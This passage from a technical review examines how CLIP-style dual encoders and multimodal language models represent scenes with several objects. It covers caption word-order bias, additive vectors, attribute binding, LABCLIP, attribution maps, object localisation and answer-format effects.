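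The strongest evidence comes from changing the training captions. Wu and Albreiki repeated Long-CLIP's fine-tuning with the sentences of each caption in random order. Moving the opening segment to the end then lowered the score by 19.9 points instead of 30.3. Both versions started from a CLIP model that already favoured early words, so a model trained on shuffled captions from the start might improve more. Lavoie and colleagues instead added training captions with the opening summary sentence removed and the remaining sentences randomly sampled and moved to later positions. For OpenAI's CLIP, swapping the first and fourth sentences then lowered the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7.

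Abbasi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training doesn't correct the imbalance. Suppose a caption contains a very large number of independent features. Two unrelated captions then have a similarity close to zero, whether the encoders use all the features or both leave out the same few. The training penalty is therefore almost the same if the encoders leave out the butterfly. This argument assumes that the other captions in the batch are unrelated. If the batch also contained "a cat, an apple and a dragonfly", leaving out the butterfly would noticeably increase the penalty.

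Training on such near misses should therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. When captions named four objects, the first name's share was 50.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, 44.3% for one model trained this way and 51.6% for NegCLIP, another such model.

### Predictions for the cat, the apple and the butterfly

A simplified model shows how the two effects might combine. Assume that each vector is a weighted sum of its objects' vectors, and that different objects' vectors have nothing in common. If name $i$ has weight $a_i$ in the caption and object $i$ has weight $b_i$ in the picture, the score is proportional to

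$$\sum_i a_i\,b_i$$

Suppose the first, second and third names have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the large object has a weight of 0.6 and the two small ones 0.2 each. These numbers are invented. The butterfly then contributes:

| Place of "butterfly" in the caption | Butterfly large | Butterfly small |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.02 |

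The butterfly contributes six times as much when it is named first as when it is named last, and three times as much when it is drawn larger. A large butterfly named last contributes as much as a small one named second, so a test with only one version of the picture and caption could not separate the effect of order from the effect of size.

The total score should depend on how well the order of mention matches the order of object size. If the cat is large, the total is 0.44 when the caption names it first, 0.32 when it comes second and 0.24 when it comes last. If all three objects have the same weight in the picture, the order doesn't affect the total, but the individual names would still contribute different amounts, which a user who looked only at the total would miss.

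### Testing order and size together

All the shares and accuracies above describe vectors or retrieval results, not relevance maps. They don't measure whether the apple's patches raised the score for the word "apple". A name with little weight in the caption vector could still have a relevance map that is faint but in the right place on the image.

A few studies look at both vectors and attention. Abbasi and colleagues measured the class token's attention as well as the image vector, and Lavoie and colleagues found that the end marker's attention in Long-CLIP declines for later words. Chew and colleagues broke image vectors down into concepts and found that, in some examples, the concept "dog" disappeared when the dog moved away from the centre. In another example, the class token's attention stayed on a table while other patches attended to a bottle and a wall socket. But attention weights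 are not attributions for a caption's score, and none of these studies measured how much each word contributed through each patch. The four-tile test does measure this, but it names the objects in a fixed order, so it can't cleanly test the effect of order.

A counterbalanced test could fill the gap. Combining the six possible orders of the names with three choices of the large object gives 18 versions. Each object is named first in six versions and is the large one in six. A dual encoder can score all 18 from three pictures and six captions. The three objects should be the same distance from the centre of each picture. Rotating them through three places would raise the total to 54 versions, which would require nine pictures and the same six captions.

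For every version, the tester would record the score, the single name closest to the caption vector, and the word-by-patch table from at least two attribution methods. Each word's total relevance over the patches of its own object would show how much that object contributed. The tester would also need the average per patch, because a large butterfly has more patches to add up. Scoring the same pictures with "a butterfly" alone would show how much size matters without competition from other names.

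ComCO could supply the cat and the apple, but the butterfly needs a new 3D model. A butterfly larger than a cat also looks odd, so the vision-language model may recognise it less well. Repeating the test with three objects of similar real size, such as an apple, an orange and a cup, would show whether the unusual sizes affect the result.

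## Whether the image and caption vectors keep the objects separate

The simplified model in the last section treated each vector as a weighted sum of its objects' vectors. Measurements show that this is approximately true of CLIP. A sum is enough to match a plain list of objects to a picture, but it can lose information about which property belongs to which object.

### What a sum keeps and what it loses

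Suppose that each caption or image vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, with one entry each for cat, apple, butterfly and dog. The caption "a cat, an apple and a butterfly" then has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). A picture of the same three objects has the same vector, so their cosine similarity is 1. A picture with a dog in place of the butterfly has the vector (1, 1, 0, 1) and scores 0.67, so the right picture ranks first.

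If the entries instead stand for red, blue, apple and butterfly, a red apple (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue butterfly (0, 1, 0, 1) add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). So do a blue apple (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red butterfly (1, 0, 0, 1). Because the two scenes have the same vector, any score computed from it is the same for both. Captions that only list nouns cannot test for this binding problem, since they don't pair colors with objects.

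The information about which colour goes with which shape is lost when colour and shape are added to form an object, before the objects are added to form a scene. A fifth entry in each object's vector can preserve it. If red and apple have the value +1 and blue and butterfly have −1, this entry can be 0.1 times the product of the object's two values. The red apple and the blue butterfly then get +0.1 each, while the blue apple and the red butterfly get −0.1 each. The scenes become (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.2), with a similarity of 0.98. Both are still sums of their objects' vectors, but an object's vector is no longer just the sum of its colour and shape vectors.

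### How close CLIP's vectors come to sums

Uselis and colleagues tested both steps on CLIP. For a scene with a red apple and a blue butterfly, the hypothesis would be

$$f(I)\approx u_{\text{red apple}}+u_{\text{blue butterfly}}\approx u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{apple}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{butterfly}}$$

The pictures each showed two objects. They came from CLEVR, which has rendered shapes in eight colours, and PUG:SPARE, which has photorealistic animals of eight species in 12 colours. The 10,000 generated captions had the form "a red cube and a blue sphere".

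One estimate of an object's vector is the average of the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, so that the other objects roughly cancel out. A second estimate takes a separate average for each position of the object in the scene, and a third uses scenes that show the object alone. The vector for a colour or shape is the average over all the scenes that contain it. These averages also include whatever all scenes have in common, so they add up properly only after the overall mean is subtracted from each vector.

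The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation among the vectors that the sums explain, using separate averages for each place. The image results are for PUG:SPARE.

| Encoder | Scenes from objects | Objects from concepts | Scenes from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, pictures | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, pictures | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

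Networks with random weights reach 0.69 and 0.53 in the first column, so a good part of the additive structure comes from the architecture. Position matters a lot for pictures. When each concept has a single average regardless of position, the last figure for CLIP's pictures falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

The difference between the first and last columns is the part that whole objects explain but separate properties do not. It is only 0.08 for captions and 0.13 for pictures, but a small part of a vector can still encode which colour belongs to which animal. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and species vectors from the picture vectors and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. These still identified the coloured animals in 85% of cases, down from 96% before the subtraction. For captions, the figure fell only from 100% to 99%.

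Subtracting the objects' vectors instead lowered accuracy on pictures to about 1%. Uselis and colleagues take this as evidence that the object vectors are responsible for recognition, but the 85% result is more informative because the method itself causes most of the drop. Once each object's average vector is removed, all objects have nearly the same average, so a linear classifier has little left to tell them apart.

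The sums fit less well with three objects, as in the running example. On CLEVR pictures, objects explain 0.72 of the variation and concepts 0.67. The structure also appears in more natural, computer-generated images of patterned mugs, chairs and similar things. In these images, the sum of two object vectors was closest to the right scene 54% of the time, out of 625 scenes.

### Replacing one object in a vector

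If a scene's vector is a sum, arithmetic should be able to edit it. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vector of one object and added that of another that differed in one property:

$$\tilde z=f(I)-u_{\text{red apple}}+u_{\text{green apple}}$$

They then checked whether the nearest real scene vector was that of the intended scene. This is a fair test of binding, because a vector that was only a sum of concepts would be equally close to the scene with the properties swapped. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 depend strongly on whether the scene's two objects share a colour or shape.

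| Scenes and source of the object vectors | Nothing shared | Colour or shape shared |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, average over scenes | 99% | 73% |
| Captions, object alone | 96% | 10% |
| CLEVR pictures, average over scenes | 100% | 38% |
| CLEVR pictures, object alone | 97% | 8% |

The paper's main results cover only the first column, and the second is in an appendix. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the representations of objects with a common property overlap in the vector, so removing one object damages the representation of the other. This fits the finding that smaller edits often worked better in those scenes. The additive description is therefore accurate for a red apple beside a blue butterfly, but much less accurate if the butterfly is also red.

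### A bag of words between image and text

A bag of words is a representation that records which words occur but not which words go together. CLIP behaves like one when it compares a picture with captions. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP the correct caption and one with the objects' properties swapped. It chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing gives 50%.

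The same vectors do contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour from the vector, then tested the classifiers on combinations of colour and object that were absent from the training scenes. On CLEVR, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for image vectors and 100% for caption vectors, compared with about 12% for guessing among eight colours.

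Guessing is too easy a baseline, though, because a classifier given only the scene's two colours can pick one and be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to detect colours and objects without linking them. Classifiers on those encoders' vectors still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so the encoders evidently weren't pure bags of words. The evidence that caption vectors keep the objects separate is therefore the 15 points between 85% and 100%, which is much less than the 88 points above guessing.

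A second experiment used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere. Linear classifiers detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance. A bag of words that kept exact counts could also solve this task, because red objects outnumber cubes only when the red sphere is present. But CLIP counts poorly, so the classifiers probably didn't rely on counts.

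Reading a colour off a caption vector is also much easier than recovering the caption. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to rebuild captions word for word from the caption vector alone. From CLIP ViT-L/14 vectors, it rebuilt 48.4% of captions like "a cat and a dog" and 23.6% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog". The nouns came from a large vocabulary and the combinations were often odd, so the language model could not guess them. So CLIP's caption vectors may separate eight colours perfectly in simple templates but still lose much of what an ordinary user would type.

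### How both vectors can hold the binding and the score still miss it

One change to the small example shows this. The image vector still has its product in the fifth entry, but the caption vector now has its product in a sixth. The picture of the red apple and blue butterfly is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0). The correct caption is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.2), and the swapped one is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −0.2). Each vector distinguishes its own scene from the swapped one, but both captions score 0.99 with the picture.

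Moving the caption's sixth entry to the fifth would fix the score, and that is a linear operation. Koishigarina and colleagues tried the equivalent on CLIP. Their method, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the caption vector by a matrix $A$ before the comparison:

$$s_A(I,T)=f(I)\cdot A\,g(T)$$

Training the matrix $A$ with swapped captions as wrong answers raised accuracy at choosing the correct caption over the swapped one from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. $A$ has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the whole CLIP model. If each caption's vector were only a sum of concept vectors, a correct caption and its swapped version would have identical vectors, and no matrix could separate them.

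Prakash and colleagues report a similar gain from a linear map on their pictures of three coloured shapes. The map raised the share of queries for which the right image ranked first from 3.5% to 72.3%. Their SigLIP tables repeat CLIP's baseline figures exactly on three datasets, so they are weak evidence that the result holds for another model.

The gains on natural captions were much smaller. On SugarCrepe, a set of photographs with slightly altered wrong captions, LABCLIP trained on COCO raised accuracy on swaps from 62% to 74%. On a test of properties in photographs, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. LABCLIP also became slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

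A result from Uselis and colleagues may explain the difference. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in each scene, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. Classifiers applied to the predicted picture vectors recognised the individual concepts 97% of the time but the objects only 17%. CLIP seems to have learned the vector for "red cube" more or less separately from those for "red sphere" and "blue cube".

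CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and PUG:SPARE has 96. A matrix of LABCLIP's size could learn to map the caption vector for each of these objects to the matching picture vector, and the additive structure would extend this mapping to captions that name several objects. This would not help with combinations missing from its training, which are common in natural captions. Koishigarina and colleagues state that their CLEVR comparison measures only binding, not generalisation to new combinations. Training $A$ on some combinations and testing it on others would show whether it generalises.

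### Does geometry rule binding out?

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP has limits that no amount of training can remove. They claim to prove that if vectors of length 1, compared by cosine similarity, represent basic image content correctly, they cannot also represent spatial relations, negation, or which properties belong to which object.

For properties, the argument starts with a picture of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Its vector should be as similar as possible to those of $x$ and $y$ and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1. Next, Kang and colleagues write an object with property $a$ as mostly the plain object, plus some amount $p$ of the text vector for the property:

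$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

If "red" is equally close to apples and butterflies, $p$ is the same for both, and likewise for "blue" with an amount $q$. Up to scaling, the vector of the whole scene is then

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

which does not depend on which object has which property.

The proof's algebra is correct, but its assumptions are much stronger than the requirements. For a vector to represent image content, Kang and colleagues require only that an object in the picture score higher than an absent one. The proof instead uses the single best vector, which cannot encode any other information. It then represents a red apple without a term for the combination of red and apple, so the binding between them is lost before the proof adds the two objects' vectors.

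The five-entry example is a counterexample. When its vectors are scaled to length 1, every object in the scene scores higher than any absent object, and the two pairings have different vectors. Making the colour entries somewhat smaller than the object entries also keeps a red apple closer to a blue apple than to a red butterfly, as required. More colours and objects would need more entries, but the requirements don't limit the number of entries.

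Kang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors to check whether their conclusion still held, and found that the similarity between the two pairings stayed at about 1. But their own condition requires only a similarity below 1. The check also provides little evidence about a trained model, in which the extra term would depend on the pairing in a regular way that both encoders could share. The proofs for spatial relations and negation use the same sum, so they also depend on the first assumption.

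LABCLIP, which re-projects CLIP's vectors, gets most swapped captions right, and fine-tuning the whole model got all of them right on the same test scenes. These results conflict with Kang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot give them the missing properties. A single vector can also hold far more information than CLIP's does. When Kamath and colleagues trained a text encoder specifically to make captions recoverable from one vector, 92.9% of captions were rebuilt word for word, compared with 28.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14.

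Uselis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained small dual encoders from scratch, with one vector per scene and cosine similarity as the score, and tested them on scenes made up entirely of new combinations. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to almost perfect when the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. A simple formula that multiplies concept vectors, as the fifth entry does, predicted these models' scene vectors well but failed to recover objects from CLIP's vectors.

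Most of these models took lists of symbols as input instead of pictures, although versions trained on drawings of coloured squares behaved similarly. Their training also gave them help that CLIP does not get, by matching scenes to single objects and including objects with swapped properties as wrong answers. The experiment shows that a dual encoder can learn to bind properties to objects, but it is no evidence that more captions from the web would teach CLIP to do so.

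Kang and colleagues make a stronger case about crowded pictures. If an image vector is an equal sum of the vectors for $k$ unrelated objects, its similarity to any one of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.58 for three objects and 0.35 for eight. On COCO photographs, they found that the score for a single object's name fell as the number of labelled objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the score for images of random noise. The score falls less for a caption that names all the objects, since the caption's vector is a sum too.

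### Why averaging phrase vectors fails

Prakash and colleagues tested whether a query can be built by averaging the vectors of separate phrases, such as "large red rubber sphere" and "small blue metallic cube", which should be possible if scene vectors are sums. The phrases worked almost perfectly on their own, but averaging them gave a Recall@10 (the share of queries with a correct image in the top ten) of 0.094, against 0.230 for the joint caption. The 0.094 was the best of several runs in which they also pushed each phrase's vector towards the desired properties before averaging, and the worst run scored 0.046.

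The two findings are compatible because they concern different sums. Uselis and colleagues rebuilt picture vectors from other picture vectors, and caption vectors from other caption vectors. Prakash and colleagues averaged caption vectors to search among pictures. In the small example, an average of phrases has its products in the sixth entry, while the pictures have theirs in the fifth. On PUG:SPARE, Koishigarina and colleagues trained classifiers to read colours from pictures and from captions. The weights of the picture and caption classifiers had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, and applying LABCLIP's matrix raised it to 0.65.

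Shared properties are probably the second reason. The scenes in the retrieval test often have many objects, and CLEVR-style objects come in only two sizes and two materials, so at least two of any three must share a size, and at least two must share a material. The edits failed when objects shared properties, and they failed worst with vectors from objects on their own, which the separate phrases also supply. Prakash and colleagues found that averaging damaged at least one property in 998 of 1,000 queries. When the colours improved, the shapes got worse 81% of the time.

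A sum that explains 84% of the variation describes the vectors well, but which ten of 1,000 similar scenes rank highest can still depend on the remaining 16%. An average also gives every object the same weight, although large objects affect a picture's vector more.

Binding may not even be the main difficulty in this test. Prakash and colleagues counted 9,644 images, out of the 10,000 that ordinary CLIP returned, that did not match the target scene's structure at all. Only the other 356 could be correct images or images with swapped properties. Applying a linear map such as LABCLIP's to each phrase vector before averaging would be an easy way to help separate the causes. If retrieval recovered, the mismatch between captions and pictures would be the cause.

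Prakash and colleagues got much better results by keeping the phrases separate. They first retrieved a shortlist with CLIP, then paired the objects in the query with those in each candidate image. This raised Recall@10 to 0.682 according to the main results, but 0.521 according to the appendix. However, the candidates' objects come from the scene annotations, which the text encoder turns into vectors. The second step therefore compares text with text, and it works only on images whose objects and properties somebody has already listed.

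### Training on joined pictures, and later remedies

An earlier remedy changed the training data. In *Semantic Compositions Enhance Vision-Language Contrastive Learning*, Aladago, Torresani and Vosoughi (2024) took the central half of each of two pictures, placed the halves side by side, and joined the two captions with "and". A photograph of a cat and one of an apple become a single example captioned "a cat and an apple". Their method, CLIP-C, draws new pairs throughout training and puts either caption first with equal probability. With the smallest training set, about 30% of the examples were joined pairs.

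The models were small and trained from scratch. With the training set of roughly three million pairs, the share of Flickr30k pictures for which the right caption ranked first rose from 35.2% to 40.7%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 18.5% to 20.5%. Joining two crops of the same picture raised ImageNet accuracy to only 19.0%, so the gain came mostly from combining different content. With a training set about four times as large, the ImageNet gain shrank to 0.4 points.

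CLIP-C trains a model on several objects at once. Because it joins examples in random order and gives each one half of the picture, it should weaken the link between an object being large and being named first. But it does little to teach the model which attribute belongs to which object. For a joined picture of a red apple and a blue butterfly, the wrong captions come from other pictures in the batch and will almost never include "a blue apple and a red butterfly", so the model can reject them from their words alone, without using word order. Aladago and colleagues also found that the models learned the joined examples faster than the ordinary ones, perhaps because the seam in the picture and the extra "and" in the caption make them easy to match.

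Most later remedies either supply the missing wrong captions, as LABCLIP does, or replace the comparison of two single vectors. Kang and colleagues took the second approach, computing the similarity of every token with every patch and training a small network to turn the resulting table into a score. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and training pictures from COCO, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of coloured everyday objects, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a harder test with CLEVR shapes, where guessing gives 25%. On a test of properties in ordinary photographs, it reached 68.1%, below the 72.4% of NegCLIP, which uses one vector per picture. The method also requires storing 197 vectors per picture instead of one and running the small network on every picture-caption pair.

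## Models that answer in text

A user can ask some vision-language models "Where are the cat, the apple and the butterfly?" and get an answer such as "The cat is on the left, the apple is in the middle and the butterfly is at the top right." Most of these models join an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, a simple open model, takes a 24 by 24 grid of patch vectors from a CLIP encoder, converts each with a small adapter network, and passes the resulting 576 vectors to the language model with the question.

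The words of the question and answer can then draw on any patch in every layer. So "apple" and "butterfly" can each take information from different patches, whereas in a dual encoder all three objects have to share one image vector. But the patches usually come before the text, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the question still doesn't change the patch vectors.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, giving each token $y_t$ a probability $p(y_t\mid I,Q,y_{<t})$ that depends on the picture $I$, the question $Q$ and the answer so far. An attribution method can explain any of these probabilities, so each generated word can have its own relevance map. But once the model has written that the cat is on the left and the apple is in the middle, "right" is a good guess for the butterfly even without the picture.

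### One map per generated word

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start with the weights that the language model uses to turn a final vector into a token's probability. They multiply these weights by each image patch's final vector to measure how strongly that patch suggests the word. In one picture, the raw map for "fork" also highlighted a plate that the answer had already mentioned. Their method, TAM, therefore subtracts a weighted mix of the maps of earlier words in the question and answer, then smooths out isolated bright spots.

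Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to interference from earlier words. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) gives the same explanation for maps of "rider" that spread onto the horse. But the raw map uses only the patch vectors and the word's fixed weights, neither of which normally depends on the text that follows the picture. The map for "fork" should therefore be the same whether or not the answer mentions a plate. The overlap more likely occurs because the plate's patches also suggest "fork".

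When a caption names three objects, TAM would subtract the maps of the other two names from each object's map. The maps could then look well separated even if the model relied on overlapping parts of the image. Li and colleagues report scores at least 8.96% above earlier methods on COCO captions, but their measure compares the maps with object outlines, which they say tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

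### Optimised masks

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, search directly for the parts of the picture that an answer depends on. They keep the model's answer fixed, replace the picture with a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$, and measure how much less likely each token becomes:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log p(y_t\mid I,Q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde I,Q,y_{<t})$$

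Suppose "left" has a probability of 0.8 with the photograph and 0.2 with the blurred copy. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39. "Cat" might fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, a difference of 0.05, because the question already contains the word. The method keeps the tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer, because it mostly sets the sentence structure. It tracks the score $f$, the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

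The method then looks for a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel sharp and 0 blurs it. With $\Phi(M)=M\odot I+(1-M)\odot\tilde I$ for the partly blurred picture, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, it solves

$$\min_M\; f(\Phi(M))-f(\Phi(1-M))+g(M)$$

The first term favours blurring the regions the answer depends on. The second reverses the mask and favours regions that are enough to support the answer when everything else is blurred. The penalty $g$ keeps the blurred area small and smooth, and that area becomes the relevance map. The search takes about 7.4 seconds per picture.

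Xing and colleagues tested this on three open model families. From MMVP, a set of 300 questions about pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart, they kept the 35% of questions for which every model's answer clearly depended on the picture. For LLaVA-1.5, the maps from their mask search scored 0.366 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.811 on insertion (higher is better). Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 0.679 and 0.441, and a newer one, IIA, scored 0.401 and 0.805. The mask search optimises nearly the same quantities that these tests measure, so its small lead over IIA is weak evidence that its maps are better.

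Blurring the whole picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on 25.3% of all MMVP questions, so the model had relied mostly on the text for those questions. Xing and colleagues judged 100 samples by eye and found that the maps sometimes highlighted irrelevant regions for correct answers and the right regions for wrong answers. The maps changed significantly with the vision encoder but not with the size of the language model (p = 0.121).

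For the three-object question, the standard version gives one map for the whole answer, which has the same limits as a single map for a joint caption. A tester could instead track "left", "in the middle" and "top right" separately to get one map per object. The object names would mostly be left out, because the question supplies them.

Other methods change how the inputs are searched or ranked. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) divides the image into irregular regions and searches for a small, ordered set of them that best accounts for the output. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks image patches and prompt words together. It finds that such joint rankings can place the visual evidence too low, and corrects this by rescaling the two groups according to how much each affects the likelihood of the response.

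### Why raw attention is a weaker guide

Attention weights are easy to read, but they show only how much a position took from each patch, not what it took or whether later layers used it. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) describes two further problems: the attention of an answer word depends on the text before it, and the special tokens that mark the start and end of the image have attention patterns that also show up in the maps of ordinary words.

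One method reads attention from words in the prompt instead of words in the answer, and subtracts the average map of the two markers. On RefCOCO, where each phrase describes one object, this put 15.8% of Qwen2-VL-7B's attention on the right object, compared with 4.4% for answer words. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 9.0% and 5.8%, and without the subtraction, the 9.0% fell to 3.3%. On a test of object parts, however, answer words did slightly better with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (8.4% against 7.6%).

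Attention from the prompt shows what the model takes in while reading "butterfly", not what led it to write "top right". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that good alignment between attention and objects does not establish a cause.

### How these models locate an object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested for causal effects by changing the patch vectors that enter the language model. They asked for the bounding boxes of 2,248 objects in COCO photographs, one object at a time. The score is the share of boxes whose overlap with the correct box reaches a threshold, averaged over three thresholds. In one test they replaced the object's patches with an average patch vector, and in another they shuffled the patches within the object.

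| Change to the picture | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Object's patches replaced | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Random 8% of patches replaced | 35.1% | 45.3% | 71.7% |
| Object's patches shuffled | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |

The object's own patches are clearly essential, since replacing a similar number of random ones made little difference. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the patches act as a container, meaning that the model draws a box around everything that looks like part of the object, however the parts are arranged. Copying object patches into the surrounding area made the predicted boxes grow to match, which supports this conclusion. The shuffling results also fit it well for LLaVA, but InternVL lost almost half its accuracy, so the arrangement must matter more for InternVL.

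A few attention heads accounted for most of the effect, mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. This is another reason to distrust attention maps averaged over all heads. Disabling the heads that mattered most for naming objects also made localisation much worse, which suggests that the models identify an object before they locate it. If so, a model that fails to recognise the butterfly should also fail to locate it, even if the butterfly's patches stand out. But none of these tests included questions about several objects at once.

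### Position information outside the object

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures of three items in a row or column. One set of pictures used objects such as an apple, a hat and a key. The models had to name the item on a given side of another. On these objects, four of the five models were right at least 96% of the time, and Pixtral-12B was right 63% of the time.

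Cui and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read an item's place in the row from its patch vectors, to find where the models store the order of the items. When they applied the classifier to the rest of the picture, it also read the place of the nearest item from background patches, so that each item's place was encoded in a strip across the picture. They then exchanged patch vectors between the left and right sides in a way that moved only the position information and left the colours unchanged. Exchanging the whole strips reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the items' own patches did not.

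If a model answers that the apple is left of the cat, some of the evidence may lie in the tablecloth around the apple. A relevance map that highlights the tablecloth could then be accurate, but a pointing game would still count it as a miss.

Cui and colleagues trace most of this information to the image encoder, with the language model providing a weaker backup. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the language model has to rebuild positions because the image encoder has largely lost them by its last layer. The two results may be compatible, since an encoder could lose the exact position and still keep the order. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried to recover a patch's exact row and column in LLaVA and InternVL, while Cui and colleagues only needed to distinguish three places, and used other models.

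Strengthening the order information also helped on COCO photographs, where the models had to choose between left and right or above and below. It corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random changes of the same kind. Qwen's reported accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.82, which matches the number of corrected answers if no right answer became wrong. Cui and colleagues chose the strength separately for each picture, so a user who had to pick one setting in advance should expect a smaller gain.

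### Pointing at objects one by one

Some models can point, which means they write out the coordinates of each object before they answer. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Molmo-7B, which was trained to point. While the model wrote an object's coordinates, its attention moved to that object, although it had not been trained on where to attend. Its attention matched the object most closely in layer 19.

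Replacing the attention for one object with that for another made Molmo more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention helped cause the output. Molmo also kept track of its progress. It skipped ahead when the replacement came from an object later in the sequence, continuing from there, but did not start again when the replacement came from an earlier one.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B either to answer directly or to point before answering. One task was to judge whether a picture of 50 coloured letters contained, for example, a blue H. Before fine-tuning, the model's attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape, which could cause binding errors. After training on pictures with one target, both versions were nearly perfect on such pictures, but only the pointing version still worked on pictures with more targets.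 In a counting task, the training pictures contained at most 10 objects. On larger counts, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well.

The pointing version also learned from more detailed answers, which listed the colour and shape of every object. These details can't explain the whole gain, because a version that wrote the same descriptions with dots in place of coordinates did worse. Performance was best when the coordinates came immediately before the description. A natural reply to the three-object question names the cat first and then gives its position, so both orders would be worth testing.

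The claim that pointing eliminates binding errors is based mainly on drawings of letters and shapes. When the models counted objects in real photographs, pointing still helped with larger numbers, but models with and without pointing had trouble even with numbers they had seen in training.

### When the answer format causes the failure

A model may locate an object correctly and still give an answer that the tester marks wrong. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed 200 COCO photographs to several models and asked which of nine places contained a named object, changing only how the places were described. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

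| Description of the nine places | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| English, such as "top-left" | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Pixel coordinates | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Coordinates from 0 to 999 | 5.0% | 59.5% |

The two models tie when the answers are in English, but either can win by a wide margin when the answers are coordinates. Each does better in the coordinate system its developers say they used in training. Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.0%, which is below chance, because it often read the numbers from 0 to 999 as pixels.

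Larger hosted models had less trouble. Gemini, as served in September 2026, scored 94.5% in English and 11.1 points lower with pixel coordinates, counting only answers that the scoring program could parse. GPT-4o showed no significant drop. When the question gave the coordinates and asked which object was there, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell by only 3.5 points, which was also not significant.

The result suggests that a tester should try plain words as well as the coordinate system a model was trained on. It doesn't show that these models would write coordinates badly if they could write them freely, because they chose from a list of places. The choice of format matters more with three objects. A model that locates each object correctly 68.5% of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right 32% of the time. At 20.0% per object, that falls to 0.8%, and the model would look incapable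 of handling a joint query.

A tester should therefore report a score for each object alongside the share of fully correct answers. The pattern of errors can also help identify the cause. If the model used the wrong coordinate system, one rescaling should move all three points onto their objects, whereas no rescaling will fix an answer that confused the apple with the butterfly. The tester should also count answers that the scoring program cannot read as a separate category. Frontera Del Valle found five cases in which a capable model had seemed to fail because of the scoring, including one where the program cut off the output before the answer began.

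### Several objects in one question, and absent ones

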